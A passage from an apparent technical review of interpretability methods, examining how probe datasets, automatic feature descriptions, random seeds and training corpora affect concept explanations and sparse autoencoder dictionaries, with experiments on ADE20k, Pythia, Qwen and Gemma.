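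The choice of images without the concept also affects the result. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) trained classifiers to find directions for medical concepts in a network that detects melanoma, a skin cancer. The classifiers were only 50–65% accurate when the negative examples were random images, and 60–75% accurate when they were images that experts had marked as lacking the concept. But in the second set, directions with opposite meanings were often the most similar. "Regular vascular structures" resembled "irregular vascular structures" more than any other concept, probably because both had been fitted against the same images without vascular structures. The classifiers seem to have learned to detect the structures, not whether they were regular. Nicolson and colleagues judged that neither set of directions could give meaningful TCAV scores.

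### What more images can and can't fix

Nobody seems to have directly replicated the comparison between ADE20k and Pascal, and Ramaswamy and colleagues acknowledge that they tested each method in only one setting. Piratla, Heo and colleagues (2023) come closest in *Estimation of Concept Explanations Should be Uncertainty-Aware*. They also found that explanations of the same network varied with the probe dataset and the list of concepts. They propose attaching an error estimate to each concept's importance, since nobody can be confident about a concept that is missing from the data.

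In *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) studied variation within a single dataset by keeping the concept examples fixed and redrawing the random ones. They proved that, under mild conditions, the variance of the direction falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random examples, and confirmed this on images, tables, text and models that combine images with text. In most settings, however, the variance of TCAV scores stayed about the same as N grew, because the score counts only the sign of S(x), which keeps changing between draws for inputs with S(x) close to zero. They recommend averaging the scores from many modest samples over using one large sample.

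Their proof also shows that as N grows, the direction converges to a limit that depends on the collection supplying the random examples. More images from ADE20k or Pascal would make that dataset's direction more precise, but there is no reason to expect the two directions to match.

The same caution applies to neuron labels. When Yan and colleagues resampled one dataset 100 times, Network Dissection gave steadier labels than CLIP-Dissect, which matches neurons to words using CLIP, a model trained on images and captions. They suggest that knowing the exact location of each concept helps. Labels that stay steady under resampling can still change a lot on a new dataset, and Network Dissection also produced the pool table and horse labels.

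### Words that are not on the list

Bau and colleagues acknowledge the main limit of a fixed vocabulary, which is that a neuron that responds to something absent from Broden will not score well. Such a neuron may end up without a label, in which case readers can at least see the gap. It may also get the nearest available word, like the neuron for horizontal lines that was labelled "crosswalk", and readers then have no sign of the mismatch.

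A longer list is not a complete remedy. Piratla and colleagues analysed a simple case in which only one concept is relevant and the researcher estimates importance with ordinary linear regression. The chance that the relevant concept comes out on top falls exponentially as irrelevant ones join the list. Ramaswamy and colleagues raise a further doubt about the words already in use. Many of them are harder for a network to learn than the scenes they are meant to explain. "Toilet", "shower", "countertop", "bathtub" and "screen door" were all harder than "bathroom", so it is questionable whether the network recognises bathrooms by way of these objects. (The comparison does favour the scenes, which had a whole network trained to recognise them, while each concept had only a linear classifier on top of a network trained for another task.)

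Several methods now work without hand-labelled concepts. CLIP-Dissect uses unlabelled images, but it still needs a set of images and a list of words, according to *From Colors to Classes* (2025). In *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025), La Rosa and Gilpin let the user name any concepts and use a segmentation model to mark them in the images. Their labels can also combine concepts, as in "(cat and white) or dog". On a ResNet18 scene classifier probed with ADE20k, these labels fitted about as well as those from human annotations. The average IoU for the strongest activations was 0.079, against 0.070 with human annotations.

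This removes the limit on words but not on images. "Pool table or horse" can be the top label only on a dataset with enough examples of both. Using one list of words for both ADE20k and Pascal would still allow a cleaner version of the 2022 experiment. "Bus" and "autobus" would no longer count as different concepts, and any remaining disagreement would come from the images or from mistakes by the segmentation model.

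Explanations can also vary between images of a single class. In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) take concept directions from CLIP's text encoder and look for the smallest sets of concepts that preserve a network's prediction when all other concepts are erased. Different groups of ship photographs had different minimal sets, and one was just "harbour". A probe dataset with few harbours would make that explanation look unimportant.

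### Should the probe data resemble the training data?

Ramaswamy and colleagues advise researchers to choose a probe dataset similar to the network's training data. To measure similarity, they reset the network's final layer and retrained it on each probe dataset to reproduce the original predictions. The retrained layer reached 75.7% accuracy on ADE20k and 63.7% on Pascal, compared with 89.3% for a bird classifier whose probe and training images came from the same source. They treat these figures as upper limits on how much of the network's behaviour an explanation from each dataset could capture. Pascal's lower figure may partly reflect its size, since it has about half as many images as ADE20k from which to relearn 365 classes.

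The advice makes sense for someone who wants to know what a neuron learned to do during training, and ADE20k is probably the better dataset for that here. But the advice is hard to follow, as the team admits, because few datasets have detailed concept labels.

This advice is worse for someone who wants to know how the network will behave in use. If people will use this scene classifier on photographs full of animals, they need to know that neuron 239 responds to horses, and probing with ADE20k would not have revealed this. Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that an explanation holds only for images like those in the probe dataset, so anyone asking about deployment has a reason to probe with deployment data.

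Data that resemble the training set can also reproduce its coincidences and so support a wrong label. In the hypothetical X-ray case, the coincidence is that cloudy lungs appear with one hospital's markings.

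## Automatic descriptions repeated on different text and different samples

Researchers usually have another language model describe a language model's dictionary features in free text instead of choosing descriptions from a list. Writing and grading descriptions this way is cheap, so researchers can repeat the procedure, change one part at a time and see how much the results change.

The procedure is still standard. *SAE Interprets MoE* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used it to work out what each of the 128 experts (alternative MLP blocks) in one layer of a Qwen3 model does. For each expert, GPT-5.5 described up to 2,000 dictionary features, using passages that activate each feature and the feature's effect on the model's next word. One expert seemed to deal mainly with Java and another with web pages. Conclusions like these depend on the descriptions being stable, which van der Ben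 and colleagues tested.

### How a language model writes and grades a description

In the basic version of their pipeline, Google's Gemini Flash reads the ten passages that activate a feature most strongly, along with the activation strengths. It is instructed to write one or two specific sentences about what all the passages have in common. Gemini Flash then grades the description in four ways.

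| Score | What the grading model does | How the score comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Predicts from the description how strongly the feature fires | Correlation between predicted and actual strengths, where 0 is chance |
| Detection | Picks out the passages that fit the description | AUC, where 0.5 is chance |
| Fuzzing | Judges whether the words marked in a passage fit the description | AUC, where 0.5 is chance |
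| Purity | Rates how clearly each passage expresses the described concept | Average precision, which is high if the passages that clearly express the concept also activate the feature most |

Simulation originally meant predicting a feature's activation strength on every token. Van der Ben and colleagues also define it this way, but they ask for only one number per passage in the instructions they print.

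The same description can score well on one test and poorly on another. Paulo and colleagues described one feature as web addresses containing query parameters, and this description scored 0.97 on fuzzing but 0.19 on simulation. The grader could distinguish marked addresses from other marked text, but could not identify which part of an address activates the feature. Another description, about verbs that link a subject to further information, scored 0.90 on fuzzing but 0.43 on detection, because it specified the right words but not the contexts in which they activate the feature. When people rated 81 descriptions, their ratings correlated most strongly with fuzzing scores (rank correlation 0.69), followed by simulation (0.60) and detection (0.59).

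### Changing one ingredient at a time

Van der Ben and colleagues studied one layer in each of two models, Pythia-160M, a small research model, and Apertus-8B, a multilingual model from Switzerland. Both dictionaries came from training on the Pile, and they stayed fixed while the team varied four parts of the pipeline separately:

- the corpus, which was the Pile, C4 (cleaned web text), Wikipedia or GitHub code, with 10,000 passages of 32 tokens from each;
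- the draw, meaning which ten passages the describing model saw out of a feature's top 100 on the Pile, with five random draws;
- the describing model, either Gemini Flash or GPT-4o-mini;
- the wording, with three paraphrases of each description.

They summarised the results with the intraclass correlation, or ICC:

ICC = variance between features ÷ (variance between features + variance within a feature across repeats)

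If one feature scores 0.8 every time and another scores 0.3 every time, the ICC is 1. If a single feature's scores vary as much as the scores of different features, the ICC is about 0, and estimates can be slightly negative. The team treats anything below 0.5 as poor. Each cell below shows the ICC for Pythia, then for Apertus.

| What varied | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
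| Corpus | 0.028 / 0.155 | 0.151 / 0.414 | 0.076 / 0.018 | 0.122 / 0.110 |
| Draw | −0.021 / −0.049 | 0.178 / 0.071 | 0.349 / 0.162 | −0.010 / −0.078 |
| Describing model | 0.568 / 0.435 | 0.747 / 0.846 | 0.295 / 0.129 | 0.480 / 0.289 |
| Wording | 0.860 / 0.930 | 0.824 / 0.926 | 0.240 / 0.267 | 0.650 / 0.849 |

The choice of text strongly affects every score, while wording has little effect on simulation and detection. The wording figures may slightly overstate the scores' stability, since Gemini Flash both wrote and graded the paraphrases. When GPT-4o-mini wrote them for Pythia, the ICC for purity fell from 0.650 to 0.459, though detection remained stable.

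Researchers often use these scores to argue that one SAE design produces more interpretable features than another. Van der Ben and colleagues compared three designs and found that design accounted for much less of the variation in scores than the four pipeline choices together. Some percentages in the paper's text don't match its appendix (the draw's share of the variation in simulation scores on Pythia is 59% in one and 50% in the other), but the ordering is the same in both.

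A low ICC can mean either that a feature's scores vary between repeats or that features hardly differ from one another. Average fuzzing scores were between 0.51 and 0.57. Paulo and colleagues got a median of 0.55 for an SAE with random weights and 0.76 for a trained one, so fuzzing was barely measuring anything here. Detection has a milder version of the problem. The grader answers yes or no on ten activating and ten other passages, so a single answer changes the score by 0.05, and the standard deviation between features in the draw experiment was only about 0.05.

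The team also asked whether the same features come out on top each time. For two lists of the k best-scoring features out of N, they computed

lift = (features in both lists ÷ features in either list) ÷ (k ÷ (2N − k)).

The second bracket is roughly the overlap expected by chance, so a lift of 1 means the lists agree no better than random ones. For simulation on Pythia, the average lift across corpora was 0.68 for the top ten, but the counts are too small to show that agreement was worse than chance. With about 190 features, two random top tens share about half a feature on average. Over the six pairs of corpora, a lift of 0.68 therefore means about two shared features in total, compared with about three expected by chance. The 95% interval runs from 0 to 2.63, which is consistent with either a complete reshuffle or a modest amount of agreement, but rules out anything like the lift of 28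 that the team found across paraphrases.

### Bacteria, computer viruses and assembly code

Feature 7223 in Pythia is a real counterpart to the invented feature for bacteria and computer viruses. The table gives slightly shortened descriptions of this feature and two others, with their simulation scores.

| Corpus | Feature 7223 (Pythia) | Feature 3070 (Pythia) | Feature 63699 (Apertus) |
|---|---|---|---|
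| The Pile | bacterial species, often in infections (0.874) | products, services or technical processes (0.813) | headings, titles or introductions (0.677) |
| C4 | specific diseases, viruses and bacteria (0.881) | promotional text for businesses and products (0.741) | physical properties of objects (0.773) |
| Wikipedia | diseases, infections and medical conditions (0.694) | disclosures, revelations or directives (0.444) | attribution of statements or beliefs (0.823) |
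| GitHub code | computer viruses, with names and authors (0.793) | assembly language comments (0.743) | assembly language code (0.822) |

Van der Ben and colleagues take the steady scores of feature 7223 as a sign that it represents a broader concept of "virus" or "infection" that spans biology and computing. They may well be right, but the scores can't show this because the team graded each description on the same corpus they used to write it. A feature with two unrelated meanings would also get steady scores, as the invented one did. Grading the Pile description on code and the code description on the Pile would be more informative, as would grading "infections of any kind" on both, perhaps with generated passages to fill gaps in either corpus.

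Feature 63699 shows the problem more clearly. Its four descriptions have nothing obvious in common, yet they all score between 0.677 and 0.823. The lowest score comes from the Pile, the text the team trained the dictionary on.

The paper presents feature 3070 as unstable because its score dropped on Wikipedia when its description changed. However, its description on code also has little to do with products and services, and its score held up there.

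The paper details four features in its corpus experiment, and for three of them, across both models, the description based on code is about assembly language. A few unusual files may rank highly for many features at once, as the question about a Snoop Dogg lyric did in the BERT study. The team also truncated each passage to 32 tokens, so many passages are probably the openings of documents. That would explain why descriptions so often mention titles, headings, abstracts and, in code, the comments at the top of a file, and it would mean that a description like "headings, titles or introductions" partly reflects how the researchers cut up the Pile.

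Comparing the descriptions themselves doesn't solve the problem either, because descriptions can evidently have high similarity scores without meaning the same thing. The team turned each description into a vector and measured the cosine similarity between the vectors, which averaged 0.840 across corpora on Pythia. The similarity for feature 7223 was 0.864, slightly above the 0.853 average for two models describing the same ten passages, even though one of its descriptions is about bacteria and another is about software. The four descriptions of feature 63699 reached 0.836.

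Scores can also vary widely when the description barely changes. Feature 2208 got almost the same description in all five draws, about algebraic equations and variable assignments, with an average similarity of 0.964. Three of the printed descriptions are identical, but their simulation scores were 0.251, 0.729 and −0.008. That spread probably comes from the passages used for grading.

### Noise or a real difference between kinds of text?

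Redrawing passages from one corpus shows how much of the disagreement between corpora could be sampling noise. For simulation scores, it seems that all of it could be. Reliability on Pythia was no better across draws from the Pile (−0.021) than across four different corpora (0.028), so the low figure across corpora is poor evidence that features are specific to a kind of text. The fall of 0.369 in feature 3070's score on Wikipedia also looks like weaker evidence, given that feature 2208's score changed by 0.906 between draws from the Pile.

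The redraws have problems of their own, though. These are the average simulation scores for each draw:

| Model | Draw 0 | Draw 1 | Draw 2 | Draw 3 | Draw 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia (239 features) | 0.206 | 0.273 | 0.522 | 0.081 | −0.124 |
| Apertus (159 features) | 0.151 | 0.205 | 0.459 | 0.085 | −0.128 |

If each feature's passages were drawn independently at random, averages over this many features should barely change between draws, and they shouldn't change together in two unrelated models. Something seems to have shifted all the scores in a draw together, possibly because the same random seed picked the same ranks from every feature's list. The ICC used for draws counts this shared shift as unreliability of individual features, so the raw figures overstate that unreliability. A rough calculation from the published averages and spreads suggests that removing the shift would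 raise the ICC for simulation to about 0.12 on Pythia and 0.04 on Apertus. Those values are still poor, and the ranking of features, which a shared shift can't affect, was also close to chance (a lift of 0.82 for the top ten on Pythia), so the shift doesn't explain all of the instability.

Each corpus was also small, with 320,000 tokens compared with the 10 million that Paulo and colleagues used. Only 143 of the 258 active Pythia features had ten or more activating passages on the Pile, so the describing model often had fewer than ten. For these features, the "top 100" passages must have numbered fewer than 100 or included some below the team's own activation threshold. A larger corpus might reduce the noise considerably.

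Van der Ben and colleagues also point to the Pile and C4, where they report that reliability was still poor even though both are general web text. The logic is good, but the evidence is hard to check. The text gives a top-ten lift of 0.68 for simulation between the Pile and C4 on both models, but the appendix lists only averages over all pairs of corpora, which are 0.68 on Pythia and 0.97 on Apertus.

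A cleaner design would take two separate samples of the Pile, generate a description from the top ten passages in each, and compare the two. The difference between them would be a fair baseline for the difference between descriptions from the Pile and Wikipedia. The existing draw experiment doesn't quite provide this baseline because it takes ten passages at random from the top 100, while the corpus experiment always uses the top ten. This mismatch may be why detection on Apertus looks more reliable across corpora (0.414) than across draws from a single corpus (0.071).

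Average detection scores don't help distinguish noise from a real difference because they barely change in either case. On Pythia they ranged from 0.611 to 0.629 across the five draws and from 0.655 to 0.688 across the four corpora. Paulo and colleagues similarly got median detection scores of 0.74 on RedPajama and 0.76 on the Pile, and concluded that the choice between them didn't matter much. That is fair for the average quality of descriptions, but an average can stay the same while some features' scores rise and others' fall, or while individual descriptions change completely.

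### Top examples or the whole range

Some of the variation comes from the researcher's deliberate choice of how strongly a passage must activate the feature to be shown. Paulo and colleagues compared three ways of choosing 40 passages for each of more than 500 features. They graded every description on 100 activating passages, ten from each tenth of the strength range, and 100 others.

| Passages shown | Median fuzzing | Median detection |
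|---|---|---|
| Top examples only | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Random activating examples | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Equal numbers from each part of the range | 0.77 | 0.74 |

The differences are small on average, but descriptions written from top examples were better at rejecting passages that don't activate the feature and worse at recognising those that activate it weakly. Grading only on top examples, as many evaluations do, would not have revealed this weakness.

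Even a feature's weakest activations carry some meaning, so a description that ignores them may miss something. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, tested this without using descriptions. They showed people four passages that activated a feature to a similar degree and one that didn't activate it, and asked them to find the odd one out. People succeeded 65% of the time overall and 78% on the strongest activations, compared with 20% for guessing. A language model doing the same task also did worst on the weakest activations but still beat chance there.

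In a second version, all five passages activated the feature, but one came from a different part of the strength range. Llama 3.1 70B found a weak example among strong ones 51% of the time. If the features were simply on or off and had a single meaning, it should have done no better than guessing, and Paulo and Belrose conclude that most of the features they studied are not like that. Some might respond to the degree of something, though the results didn't fit this well either. Their SAEs came from a very small model, so the proportions may differ in other models. When a feature isn't simply on or off with a single meaning, a description based on its top ten passages describes it at full strength and may be a poor guide to the passages on which it usually fires.

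### Writing descriptions afresh on the data under study

If descriptions depend on the text, researchers can write a new one for each dataset instead of looking for a general one. In *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data*, Carlson (2025) argues that economists who analyse written survey answers should do this. The descriptions that come with a public SAE are based on a large, poorly documented body of internet text, and Carlson argues that they usually transfer badly to other data.

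Carlson's method runs survey answers through a language model with an existing SAE and tests which features fire more often in one group's answers than in another's. A language model then describes those features based on the answers that activate them most. In one reanalysis, some participants had read an expert's account of how pent-up demand after the pandemic caused inflation, and explained inflation in their own words the next day. Of 5,420 features, 162 differed between this group and the control group, including one described as words like "consumer", "demand" and "spending".

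The method grades each description on answers held back from the start. The score estimates the description's accuracy for a stated population, with a margin of error, whereas most grading is vague about what its score estimates. The margin can be wide. Another reanalysis, of workplace emails written with or without ChatGPT, held back about 30 emails, so an accuracy of 75% could be off by about 15 percentage points in either direction.

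The pass mark is also too easy to reach for rare features. Carlson counts a description as good if its accuracy is above 75%, a benchmark taken from Paulo and colleagues. But Paulo and colleagues graded on equal numbers of activating and non-activating passages, so a useless description would score about 50%. Carlson grades on answers as they occur, without balancing the two groups. If a feature fires in 10% of answers, a description that never matches anything is 90% accurate. Carlson also defines precision and recall, which would expose such a description, but uses accuracy in the reanalyses.

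A fresh description is the right choice for someone who wants to know what a feature picks up in a particular survey. For feature 7223 in a collection of code, the correct description would be "computer viruses". But a fresh description can't be used to predict what the feature will do on other text, and it doesn't remove sampling noise. Carlson advises against pooling results from several splits of the data, because the descriptions will probably change from one split to the next.

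### A stability check and a reporting checklist

Van der Ben and colleagues want researchers to keep using automatic descriptions, since no other method scales to millions of features, but to measure their stability first. Their *stability check* repeats the evaluation several times, changing only one factor. By default, that factor is the random draw, which is the easiest to repeat. A score passes if its ICC is at least 0.5 and the lift for the top features is at least 2. In their experiments, no score reached an ICC of 0.5 across draws or across corpora on either model.

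They tested whether scores are consistent, not whether they are correct, and describe passing as a minimum condition. The default version can miss the most important failure in describing what a feature means. Repeated draws from the Pile could give feature 7223 the description "bacterial species" every time, with excellent scores, and never include a computer virus. Changing the corpus would reveal this failure, but a score that is inconsistent across corpora may be noisy or may belong to a specialised feature. Researchers need to vary both the corpus and the sample, ideally with several draws from each corpus.

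The team's *minimum reporting checklist* asks for five things:

- the name, size and subject matter of the corpus;
- the number of activating examples and how the researchers selected them;
- the number of independent draws, with a single draw acknowledged as a limitation;
- the name and version of the describing model;
- at least one measure of stability.

The experiments behind these proposals used 100 to 267 features per condition, one grading model and one layer of each network, and the team doesn't claim that the results hold beyond that. The checklist could include the grading model, since Paulo and colleagues found that a smaller grader gave the same descriptions lower detection scores (0.70 instead of 0.74). It could also include the length of the passages and which part of a document they come from, which a reader would need to judge a description like "headings, titles or introductions".

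## Dictionaries trained on different text

In the experiments so far, the features stayed the same while researchers changed the text or images used to describe them. Changing an SAE's training text changes the features themselves. If that text has very few requests for dangerous information, the dictionary may have no feature for such requests, and a better probe dataset won't produce one.

### Why rare concepts may get no entry

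An SAE has a fixed number of entries, and training adjusts them to reduce the average reconstruction error over the training text. Roughly speaking, an entry for a concept reduces the average error by

(share of tokens where the concept occurs) × (error removed each time it occurs).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an entry for harmful requests would remove 100 units of squared error each time, and an entry for a quirk of punctuation would remove only 1. In a general corpus with one harmful request per million tokens and one punctuation quirk per thousand, the first entry would remove an average of 0.0001 units per token and the second would remove 0.001, ten times as much. With the same network and the same concept, but a corpus of chats with a harmful request every 2,000 tokens, the first entry would remove 0.05 units per token, far more than the punctuation entry.

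When a concept has no dictionary entry of its own, several entries for related concepts may together approximate it, or a broader entry may include it. Otherwise it stays in the reconstruction error, which no entry's description covers.

Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs when asked, but a dictionary with 34 million entries had features for only about 60% of them, an example that O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) cite in *Resurrecting the Salmon*. So a researcher who searches a dictionary for a deception feature and finds none can't conclude that the model doesn't represent deception. A larger dictionary has room for rarer concepts, though some of the extra entries split common concepts into finer ones.

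### One chat model, two dictionaries

The clearest controlled test is a 2024 experiment on Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat, a small chat model. The experimenters trained one SAE on the Pile and another on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of conversations between people and chatbots. Both SAEs had 32,768 entries and were trained with the same settings on 400 million tokens, using activations from the same middle layer. The experimenters also wrapped the Pile passages in the model's chat format, as though a user had typed them. They then tested each SAE on both kinds of text.

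| Trained on | Tested on | Active features per token | Variance explained | Model performance recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chats | Chats | 57 | 81.2% | 96.2% |
| The Pile | Chats | 75 | 75.4% | 95.1% |
| Chats | The Pile | 71 | 74.2% | 93.7% |
| The Pile | The Pile | 63 | 80.8% | 97.1% |

The last column shows how well the model still predicts text when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the real activations. It is 100% for a perfect reconstruction and 0% if zeros replace the activations. Each dictionary did better, and needed fewer active features, on the kind of text it was trained on. The test was small, with 20 passages of 2,048 tokens per evaluation, and the gaps are modest. Someone who saw only this table might reasonably use the Pile dictionary to study chats.

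The gap was much larger for one particular concept. Earlier work had found a "refusal direction" that largely controls whether a chat model declines a request:

r = (average activation on harmful instructions) − (average activation on harmless instructions).

This gave the experimenters a known target. They ranked each dictionary's features by how differently they fired on the two kinds of instruction, then found the weighted sum of the top k that came closest to r. It took more than 32 features from the Pile dictionary to get closer to r than a single feature from the chat dictionary. That chat feature also worked better in a steering test than the closest match from the Pile dictionary.

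The features' descriptions fit this result. In the chat dictionary, the two features that favoured harmful instructions most strongly fired at the end of harmful requests, just before a refusal. In the Pile dictionary, one of the corresponding features often fired at the end of the assistant's replies, and the other fired on line breaks, often in text about chemistry. The Pile feature closest to r seemed to be about harm in general, and fired on words like "bomb" and "terrorists". The experimenters suggest that harmful text is common in the Pile but harmful instructions are rare. They call their interpretations shallow, but they used the same chats to interpret both dictionaries' features, so the probe dataset can't explain the contrast.

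They also trained two dictionaries on the base model, the version of Qwen before its training as a chat assistant. A dictionary trained on the base model with chats rebuilt the refusal direction better than one trained on the chat model with the Pile. The choice of text therefore mattered more for this purpose than the choice of model, even though the direction came from the chat model.

The experiment covers one small model and one older type of SAE, with a single dictionary for each combination of model and text. Repeating it with new random seeds might have given a different result, and other researchers have since measured how much seeds matter.

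### How different would the dictionaries be anyway?

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same model and the same tokens in the same order, changing only the random seed that sets the starting weights. They then paired the features of two dictionaries one to one to maximize total similarity, once for the directions an SAE uses to detect features and once for those it uses to rebuild activations. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each (an angle of about 45 degrees or less).

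Dictionaries of 131,000 entries trained on Llama 3 8B with different seeds shared only about 30% of their features. Dictionaries of about 33,000 entries for the much smaller Pythia-160M shared 42%. Even with nine seeds, about 35% of a dictionary's features appeared in none of the other eight.

Many of the unmatched features were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description scored 0.865 on detection, but its alignment with its partner in the other dictionary was only 0.10. A single dictionary probably lacks some interpretable features that would appear in one from another run.

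Paulo and Belrose found that the overlap fell as dictionaries grew and rose with longer training. It was also lower for TopK SAEs, which keep only the k largest activations for each token, than for older ReLU SAEs, which use a penalty to keep activations sparse. A second 2025 paper whose title begins *Position*, about consistency between SAEs, reports a more optimistic result, a consistency score of about 0.80 for TopK SAEs on language-model activations, given suitable design and training. That score is the average similarity of matched features, so it isn't directly comparable with the share of features above a similarity threshold. For example, the average would be 0.80 if 70% of pairs had a similarity of 0.95 and the rest had 0.45.

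*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* compares dictionaries trained with 96 different seeds on one layer of GPT-2. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other dictionaries, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. Longer training reduced the share of unstable features, which levelled off at around 8% after 10 billion tokens.

The unstable features fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. Removing them did much less damage to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many to make up for the lower firing rate.

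The unstable features changed individually from seed to seed, but together they occupied much the same region of activation space each time, so they weren't pure noise. The researchers reproduced this with artificial data containing 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly, but features in the plane had only about a 25% chance of reappearing with a new seed. Any two non-parallel directions in a plane are enough to describe it, so dictionaries can contain different directions and still represent the same plane. In such cases, comparing features one by one overstates how much the dictionaries differ.

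### What is left to blame on the text

*SAE Training Dataset Influence in Feature Matching* directly compares the effects of seeds and text, using GPT-2 small. The figures below are for dictionaries with 12,288 entries.

| What differed | Features with a match |
|---|---|
| Seed only, both trained on TinyStories | 55.7% |
| Seed only, both trained on OpenWebText | 54.9% |
| Text: the Pile and RedPajama | 29.5% |
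| Text: OpenWebText and RedPajama | 23.6% |
| Text: OpenWebText and TinyStories | 15.5% |
| Text: the Pile and TinyStories | 11.5% |
| Text: RedPajama and TinyStories | 6.2% |

TinyStories is a collection of simple synthetic stories, so its low overlap with web text isn't surprising. The Pile and RedPajama are a fairer test because both are large, general collections. The dictionaries trained on these two collections used the same seed, yet they had only about half as many matches as two dictionaries trained on the same text with different seeds.

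The study allowed several features to match the same partner, which probably makes all these percentages somewhat too high. A bigger problem is that it did not compare dictionaries trained on two separate samples of the same corpus. If a new sample reduced matching as much as a new seed does, the difference between the corpora would account for about 26 percentage points of the mismatch between the Pile and RedPajama. This is a rough estimate from one small model.

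New samples may well be that disruptive, at least when they are small. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on different amounts of the same web corpus and compared them with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. They counted shared features in the same strict way as Paulo and Belrose. These are the results for Gemma 2 2B, where BatchTopK is a variant of TopK:

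| Training tokens | ReLU features shared with the reference | BatchTopK features shared with the reference |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 28% | 2% |
| 25 million | 41% | 17% |
| 50 million | 47% | 29% |

The dictionaries probably started from the same random weights, since two of the three matched pairs printed in the paper have the same index number in both dictionaries. If so, the low figures come from the amount of data rather than the seed. Reconstruction was already close to the reference at 5 million tokens, so good reconstruction is poor evidence that a dictionary's individual features would reappear in another dictionary.

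Matched features can still get different descriptions. In one moderately similar pair, the feature from the 5-million-token dictionary was described as being about cancer, diseases and medical research, and the one from the reference dictionary as being about mathematical expressions and code.

When Ghosh and colleagues trained dictionaries on activations that were far apart from one another instead of randomly chosen ones, automatic descriptions scored better in 79% of matched comparisons, but reconstruction was worse. So two dictionaries trained on the same number of tokens from the same corpus can differ because of how researchers sampled the tokens.

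The Qwen result still looks fairly solid. It used ReLU dictionaries, and in the GPT-2 study only 0.3–0.6% of the features in such dictionaries were unstable, compared with 10% for the main TopK setting. Three dictionaries trained on chat text also reconstructed the refusal direction better than the chat model's Pile dictionary did. One of the three came from the base model, and another was trained only on the users' instructions, about 100 million tokens in all. The result is therefore unlikely to be due to one chat dictionary turning out unusually well by chance, though it is harder to rule out that the Pile dictionary turned out unusually badly.

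The training text and the random seed may also interact. Unstable features tend to be rare, so a concept that is rare in the training text might get a dictionary entry under some seeds but not others. Training several dictionaries on the Pile with different seeds and counting how many contain a clear refusal feature would test this.

### Training a dictionary for one domain

The simplest remedy is to train a dictionary on the kind of text one wants to study. O'Neill and colleagues did this for medicine, using 195,000 medical questions and answers (about 50 million tokens) and Google's Gemma 2 models. Their dictionaries explained about 15–20% more variance than dictionaries of the same size in Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs trained on broad text. The medical dictionaries had features for infectious mononucleosis, taste sensations and the hair cells of the inner ear. The Gemma Scope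 features they give as examples on medical text include ones for the word "often", the articles "a" and "an", and forms of the verb "get".

The comparison favours the medical dictionaries in several ways. Training used 49 million of the roughly 50 million tokens, leaving little text for a separate test. The description scores are for a medical dictionary of 65,000 entries and a Gemma Scope dictionary of 32,000. The examples were selected, and the medical dictionaries also contain some unimpressive features, such as one for the letters "lapse" in "prolapse".

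"Medical text" is too broad a label for the training data. About 94% of the examples come from one collection of entrance-exam questions, so the dictionary may be better suited to medical exams than to doctors' notes. The amount of data is also a concern. At 50 million tokens, fewer than half of the features in Ghosh and colleagues' Gemma dictionaries strictly matched the larger reference, but that figure may not apply to O'Neill and colleagues' work, which used a different type of SAE.

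A domain dictionary makes sense for a researcher who already knows what they want to study. It is much less useful for finding unexpected behaviour, because the researcher has to guess which domain the behaviour belongs to.

In oversampling, a milder version of the same idea, researchers keep a broad corpus but add extra text on one subject. The Transformer Circuits Thread describes doing this with biology text to get more faithful biology features for classifiers that detect harmful prompts about biological weapons. By the arithmetic above, if a concept appears ten times as often, an entry for it removes ten times as much error. But if the dictionary stays the same size, the extra biology entries must replace entries for something else.

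### Adding entries to an existing dictionary

Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, avoid this trade-off by leaving the old dictionary alone and adding a small one. If the old SAE turns an activation x into the reconstruction x̂, its error is e = x − x̂. They train a second SAE on text from the new domain to predict e, then add the two outputs:

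x ≈ x̂ + ê.

The added module had 1,024 entries, with about five active per token. The table shows the share of variance explained for Qwen 2.5 7B. The last two columns cover continuing to train the whole dictionary on the new domain instead.

| New domain | Original dictionary | With added module | Whole dictionary retrained | Retrained dictionary on general text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 0.571 | 0.716 | 0.837 | 0.448 |
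| Russian | 0.455 | 0.725 | 0.829 | 0.517 |
| UN debates | 0.693 | 0.774 | 0.850 | 0.515 |

The original dictionary explained 0.719 of the variance on general text, and adding any one of the modules changed this by less than 1%. Retraining the whole dictionary worked best on the new domain but made it much worse elsewhere. Someone who only wants to study UN debates might reasonably accept that, but they would no longer have a general dictionary.

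Koriagin and colleagues used a billion tokens for each module. With fewer than 100 million, a module could reduce the variance explained on general text by up to 31%, which is a serious drawback in fields where text is scarce. Modules can be combined, and with all three added at once, the dictionary explained 0.770 of the variance in UN debates and 0.715 on general text.

The chemistry module's features seem to be missing from the original dictionary. The original feature most similar to the module's hydrogen chemistry feature was about personal relationships, and the one most similar to its oxygen feature was about numerical thresholds. Automatic descriptions of the module's features also scored better on detection than descriptions of the original features (0.75 against 0.67), although the researchers tested the module's on chemistry text and the original dictionary's on general educational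 text. A module learns to correct the mistakes of a particular dictionary, so its features depend on what that dictionary missed as well as on the language model. A module built on a different dictionary might divide chemistry into different features.

Researchers have also proposed realigning an existing dictionary to new data geometrically.

### Training on text the model writes

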